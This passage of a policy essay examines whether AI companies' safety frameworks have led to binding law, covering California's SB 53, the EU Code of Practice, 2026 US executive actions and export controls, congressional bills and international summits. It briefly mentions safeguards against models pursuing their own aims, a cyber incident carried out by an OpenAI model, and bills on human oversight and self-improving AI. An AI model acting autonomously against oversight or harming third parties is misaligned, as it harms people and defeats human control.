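| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute; 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million; $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

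SB 53 sets no standard of its own for how safe a model must be, so an early dispute over the law was about what OpenAI had promised in its safety framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as High for cybersecurity, and the group said the framework therefore required safeguards against the model pursuing its own aims. OpenAI denied any violation. It said the framework required those safeguards only when a model could also work autonomously for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

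It is harder to say how far the frameworks caused these laws. Williams and Freund describe them as a foundation for regulation around the world, including California's, and the close match between SB 53 and existing company practice supports this view. But public concern about AI was rising regardless of the frameworks. Without frameworks to copy, legislators might have passed nothing, or something closer to SB 1047.

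### Who decides what is acceptable

Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that having something like an RSP was a substantial part of the most promising regulation that had passed or nearly passed. He did not think anyone had come close to a law requiring specific, ambitious safeguards, or a pause under certain conditions. A commenter objected that the EU's Code already did this. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) summarises the Code's Measure 4.2 as having signatories base their decisions to develop, release or use a model on whether they deem its systemic risks acceptable.

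The commenter is right that the Code contains a rule for stopping, which Karnofsky's remark about pauses overlooks. But each company that signs the Code writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. It has to justify them to the EU's AI Office, which can challenge a weak justification, and the Commission can act against a model that breaches the AI Act. Outsiders therefore have more influence than in California, where developers set their own thresholds without needing an official's approval. Still, neither the Code nor SB 53 fixes a level of risk at which every company must stop. Karnofsky is right about specific safeguards, since neither lists any that would make a dangerous model acceptable.

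The commenter also thought that every major developer had agreed to comply with the Code. But Meta refused to sign it, and also opposed SB 1047 and the RAISE Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025).

It matters who sets the criteria, because a company's judgement of acceptable risk affects its own revenue. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that even a company founded out of concern for safety faces pressure to maximise profit, because it needs investors' money to stay at the frontier. Karnofsky describes pressure to find that models had not crossed Anthropic's thresholds, which fits this argument. A law that lets companies set their own thresholds does not remove that pressure, although publication at least lets outsiders see the result.

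A company may also lawfully weaken its framework. Under California's SB 53, a developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Under the Code, a signatory sends the AI Office its updated framework and explains the changes. The AI Office can object if the new version no longer manages the risks adequately, but SB 53 has no such test. Companies can be penalized under SB 53 for breaking their current promises or making misleading statements about them, but not for weakening those promises.

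Companies can also keep their legal obligations separate from their voluntary commitments. In December 2025 Anthropic became the first major developer to publish a plan for complying with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The company said the plan would meet its legal duties, while the RSP would remain a voluntary policy. Two months later it could drop the promise to pause from the RSP without rewriting its SB 53 plan.

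Such a law could even encourage companies to promise less, since a vague framework is harder to violate than a precise one. This incentive will be stronger for companies that care less about safety. There is no sign that it explains Anthropic's rewrite, which Karnofsky began pushing for in February 2025, seven months before SB 53 became law.

Karnofsky also noticed that policymakers care a lot about which safeguards are feasible without slowing the industry down, which fits his original hope that they would more readily require what developers already do. This supports premise 2 for less burdensome safeguards but is a problem for the argument as a whole, because premise 1 holds that companies will not adopt the most burdensome safeguards until a law binds their rivals. If legislators wait for companies to adopt a safeguard before requiring it, neither will act first. Frameworks can help turn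 a safeguard into law once some company has found it bearable, but no company has yet found protection against the best-resourced states bearable.

### Proposals for binding frameworks

Researchers have proposed several ways to make legal frameworks more substantive. *Responsible Scaling*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compares Anthropic's original policy with British government guidance and mainly recommends that companies define risk thresholds that others can verify. A regulator could then establish that a company had crossed a threshold without relying on the company's interpretation of its own tests.

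Campos would first set a limit on the risk itself. AI specialists, professional forecasters and risk managers would estimate the chance of each kind of disaster, and the developer would have to bring the total below the limit. He thought five people could produce a solid first version in six months. One critic replied that a wrong number is worse than a vague statement because it gives false confidence. Campos partly agreed. He said the nuclear industry's early estimates had been overconfident, so he would check the figures against other kinds of safety analysis. His proposal would let the public argue about how much risk to accept, which current frameworks leave largely to engineers and executives.

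*From Principles to Rules* (2024), by Jonas Schuett and colleagues at GovAI, proposes a way to regulate AI while nobody yet knows which detailed rules to write. Legislators would first require developers to follow broad safety principles, and a regulator would closely supervise how they did so. As knowledge and government expertise grew, the regulator could replace some principles with specific rules. This answers Campos's complaint that weak policies stay weak, if the regulator has the staff and authority to tighten them.

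Karnofsky says that if political will surged, he would recommend a system inspired by the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves new medicines. Developers would have to make the case that their risks were low, but could choose how to keep them low. Anthropic's current RSP takes this approach in its recommendations for the whole industry. Such a system would take the final decision away from the developer more directly than the other proposals, provided that the regulator could refuse permission. The regulator would also need officials who understand frontier models well enough to reject a bad argument.

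### The reassessments of 2026

When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, Hubinger returned to his 2023 argument. He wrote in February 2026 that the case for RSPs had always depended heavily on their becoming regulation, which was now "extremely unlikely to happen", so people should put less weight on that case. He described the new RSP as relying on transparency instead. SB 53 and the Code already existed by then, so he presumably meant that the hard limits he had hoped for were unlikely, not that no law would be based on frameworks.

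Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, gave a fuller explanation in an exchange that Mowshowitz reprinted. Thomas said that the early commitments were meant to raise the odds of if-then rules becoming law, and that they had failed. Political will had changed, uptake by other companies was limited, and precise thresholds had proved very hard to specify years in advance. Thomas counted this last failure as a partial success because companies had discovered the problem before legislators wrote it into law. This is a fair defence of frameworks as a testbed, but it also means that the most distinctive thing they tested, a precise trigger for stopping, did not work well enough to copy.

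Habryka was blunter: "If-then commitments are dead." He urged people to push for measures that would take effect immediately, such as making developers liable for the harm their models cause or halting the construction of data centres. He thought SB 1047 had come closest to success, and its liability provisions did not depend on tests of dangerous capabilities. But SB 1047 also required a written safety protocol, which a later contributor to the 2023 discussion of Anthropic's policy cited as a sign of the RSP's influence. Both camps can therefore claim some credit for the bill, but they also have to explain why it failed.

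Karnofsky accepted that some of the RSP project's original hopes now looked untenable, though he did not consider the matter settled. He thought the lack of political will was an even stronger argument against campaigning for an immediate pause. Hubinger and Habryka both wrote before the federal moves of autumn 2026, so their forecasts are based on the politics of the previous winter.

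## Will governments act in time and with enough force?

Premise 3 requires governments to act early enough and with enough power that a company cannot simply decline. The American record matters most because the companies with the strongest models are American. By early December 2026, the federal government had intervened several times, once within days of a model's release, but Congress had passed no law on the safety of frontier models.

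### From Biden's order to the fight over state laws

President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, six weeks after Anthropic published the first RSP. It required developers of the largest models to report their training plans and safety tests to the government, under the Defense Production Act of 1950. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

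Republicans in Congress tried to stop the states from regulating AI by putting a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium in July 2025, which left California free to pass SB 53 that September. The vote shows how unpopular the moratorium had become, but refusing to block the states is much easier than agreeing on a federal rule.

In December 2025 Trump issued an executive order in another attempt to preempt state AI laws. He told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws by 11 March 2026, according to Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order relied on lawsuits and on threats to withhold federal money. SB 53 took effect on schedule three weeks after the order.

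### The interventions of 2026

The administration changed course after Anthropic announced in April 2026 how good its Mythos model was at hacking. Officials drafted an order under which developers could voluntarily give the government early access to their strongest models. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), the White House invited the heads of the leading companies to a signing on 21 May but cancelled it about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already in the air. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had telephoned the president that morning.

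Trump signed a version of the order on 2 June. The National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers are expected to give the government access to these models 30 days before sharing them with other "trusted partners". Officials had planned on 90 days, according to Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*. The order expressly does not create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

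Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and Fable, the version it had released to the public that week. Everyone lost access to the models, although the Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and Altman said the company had planned an open launch until the government asked it not to. The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July.

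Conner (2026) calls this a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, for the Center for American Progress, argues that the government now determines what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can use it. No single step amounts to a licence, but after what happened to Anthropic, a request to OpenAI carried an implied threat. Conner works for a left-leaning think tank hostile to Trump, but the diagnosis is not confined to Trump's opponents. Sacks reportedly warned in May that voluntary review could become licensing.

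A licence granted this way is a poor substitute for the rule in premise 3. Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the administration reportedly finished its framework for reviewing models in early August but did not publish it, and that the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for information about it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the framework treats all developers alike. Anthropic, which had to withdraw its models in June, had itself publicised the danger two months earlier, so other companies may conclude that it is safer to publicise less.

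Executive action is also easy to reverse. Biden's order lasted less than 15 months, the export controls on Anthropic lasted 19 days, and one telephone call helped stop a signing ceremony. A law would bind the next president as well as the companies. Just Security argued in June that courts would quickly block a compulsory permit scheme that had no basis in statute. The administration has avoided that test by getting companies to agree. Export controls do rest on statutes, but Congress wrote those statutes to govern what foreigners can obtain, so they are poorly suited to deciding whether a model is safe for Americans.

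### The September accord and the task force

In September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord on "super intelligence". Trump called it "morally binding" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it until about 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology. Its first official meeting commissioned a report on AI risk and did not discuss new laws or rules.

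The accord contained four commitments but no dates. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies accepted deadlines in December. By 31 December each company must have an internal team monitoring safety, an outside auditor under contract, and a published timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors' work itself has no deadline.

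Only two of the federal steps described so far, Biden's reporting requirement and the June 2026 export controls, placed enforceable duties on developers, and neither is still in force against them. The December 2025 order instructs federal agencies, and the June order and the accord depend on companies' consent.

The administration has reasons to prefer voluntary cooperation. The White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, attributes America's lead in AI partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". Trump said he had postponed signing it because he did not want to "get in the way" of the lead over China. A company that submits to review does ship later than one that doesn't. Frazier and Rozenshtein accept this, and also doubt that the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, has enough staff to review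 every model. Cooperation can also be quick. The companies accepted outside auditors within about three months of signing the accord, whereas SB 53 requires none.

Frazier and Rozenshtein nevertheless think that opposing an orderly process will lead to a worse one. If a dangerous model appears and the government has no settled procedure, they expect it to improvise under pressure and probably overreach. They published this on 26 May, 17 days before the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic. Cooperation also leaves premise 1 unanswered, because a company that is losing the race can withdraw its consent just when its safeguards become expensive.

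### Three proposals in Congress

Congress has moved from general concern to detailed drafts in about six months. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft that would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. Safety groups objected that it would turn a minimum standard for state laws into a federal maximum, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, put the time from draft to bill at only seven weeks.

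Progress then slowed. By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte's formal support. In the first week of December, Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, and Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published a draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

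| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Jacobs and Beyer (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
| Who checks models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standard | Government approval | Government safety standards |
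| Limits on the pace of development | No | No | Yes, if the regulator imposes them |
| Status in early December 2026 | First version introduced in July, since revised | Introduced 3 December | Discussion draft, 2 December |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what premise 3 requires. It would let CAISI make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable if their models took harmful actions against third parties that no one intended. The MONITOR Act would write something like the administration's current practice into law. The FRONTIER Act is closer to a transparency law with independent checks. Its July version allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's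 *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

None of these bills is law, and any that haven't passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 will expire and have to be reintroduced. Even a strong statute might not cover some of a lab's rivals. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

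### How long it takes

Anthropic published its first RSP in September 2023. SB 53 took effect a little over 27 months later, in January 2026, and it is only a transparency law in one state, which is a weaker rule than premise 3 requires.

Karnofsky reported in February 2026 that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of crossing the next thresholds within two years, or by February 2028. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law. Even if it had become law on the day the draft appeared, those measures would have started in June 2028, four months too late. If Congress passes it at the end of 2027, which would still be quick for a law of this size, most of it will start in mid-2029.

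These dates could be wrong in either direction. The thresholds may take longer to reach, since a reasonable probability is not a prediction. But the threshold for hacking has arguably been reached already, since OpenAI placed its Astra model at the company's own Critical threshold in September 2026. Legislators could also shorten the delay, and the draft would give the Commerce Secretary emergency power to halt a dangerous model almost immediately. But security against theft takes years to prepare, so a government that waits for the emergency will have few options other than ordering a halt.

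Delays can also continue after a law takes effect. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposed federal framework and found that its main requirements, such as evaluations of severe risks and third-party audits, relied on methods that did not yet exist. It compared the problem with a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, which still lacked a settled definition four years later. CAISI would have to turn phrases such as "meaningful human oversight" into pass-or-fail tests for companies.

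### Public support and the 2026 elections

Most Americans favour regulating AI. In a Gallup survey of 3,128 adults in April and May 2025, 80 per cent preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, while 9 per cent preferred developing AI as fast as possible even with fewer rules. When the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 adults in August 2024 which worried them more, 58 per cent said that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI and 21 per cent said that it would go too far. A poll published by the newsletter Transformer in December 2026 found that voters want the next president to back a slowdown.

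Respondents gave up nothing by answering this way, and Gallup's question mentioned slower development but not higher prices, lost jobs or a Chinese lead in AI. When Gallup asked an open-ended question in 2025 about the country's most important problem, few people named AI. A legislator risks little by ignoring a popular policy on an issue that few voters prioritize, especially when well-funded groups are campaigning on both sides.

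Anger about AI can evidently move legislators, but so far it has moved them furthest on local costs. In September 2026, the House passed a bill on data centres' electricity costs while the safety bills were still waiting for a vote. In the November elections, voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, by CNBC's count, but the campaigns were mostly about electricity bills, water and pollution.

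The change in control of Congress may matter more. Democrats, who lead all three proposals, take over in January 2027 and will decide which bills get hearings and votes. They will still need Republican votes in the Senate, where most bills require 60 of 100 votes, and either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override a veto. Maloy's support for the SAFE AI Act is therefore useful, but it is one Republican vote. On present evidence, a federal transparency law with outside audits looks more likely before 2028 than binding limits on development.

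### Expectations of an international rule

An American law would not bind Chinese developers, but early supporters of safety frameworks had some reason to hope for international agreement. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed with the EU that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set themselves. Governments there also agreed to work on shared thresholds before the next summit.

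They set none at Paris in February 2025. The hosts had renamed the meeting the AI Action Summit and given more attention to investment and adoption. US Vice President JD Vance told delegates that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future, and the United States and Britain both declined to sign the final statement. India called the 2026 summit in New Delhi the AI Impact Summit and focused on access and development. In little more than two years, governments had gone from calling catastrophic risk a shared problem to treating it as one topic among many.

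On 30 November 2026 the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham has indicated that these principles should come before a British AI bill. If so, the compact could delay the bill, which is the one binding measure Britain can adopt alone, and the compact's principles won't be binding until countries write them into law.

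### Whether danger brings regulation

Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, argued in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023) that society was unlikely to ignore the danger until it was too late, as many stories of AI catastrophe assume. He expected people to see what AI could do as it grew more powerful and to demand rules. He concluded that safety advocates should worry less about whether governments would act and more about whether they would act well.

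Much of 2026 fits that prediction. Mythos led to an executive order within two months. In July, members of the House proposed letting the government shut down risky models. Their proposal followed a cyber incident, carried out by an OpenAI model, that *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported as "unprecedented". Another bill, on monitoring AI that improves itself, was a response to a letter from more than 1,300 AI company employees, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. Hubinger wrote in February that regulation with hard limits was extremely unlikely. Legislators have since drafted such regulation, so his forecast looks too confident, though it has not yet been proven wrong.

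Governments may still respond late, as Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) explain in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. Demands for stronger evidence sound reasonable, but industries have often used them to delay rules. The paper compares a doctor who urged Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence" with members of Congress who opposed SB 1047 in similar terms. Companies also control much of the evidence about their own models, and a good record can mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine times before it exploded on its tenth launch.

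Tobacco and fossil fuels were both regulated slowly, so they cannot show how often governments are slow. Governments agreed to restrict the chemicals that damage the ozone layer in 1987, two years after scientists reported the hole over Antarctica and while industry still disputed the science. But substitutes for those chemicals were in sight, and nobody has a cheap substitute for a frontier model.

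Casper and colleagues recommend starting with "process regulation", which governs how developers work and report, because it produces the evidence needed for stricter rules. SB 53 is one such law. Their advice is sensible if there is time for a second step, but premise 3 requires the stricter rules to be in place by the time the thresholds are reached. Governments have also found hacking an unusually easy danger to notice, because a model can break into a real system without killing anyone. A legislature that waits for clear proof of the danger from biological weapons may get it only from an attack.
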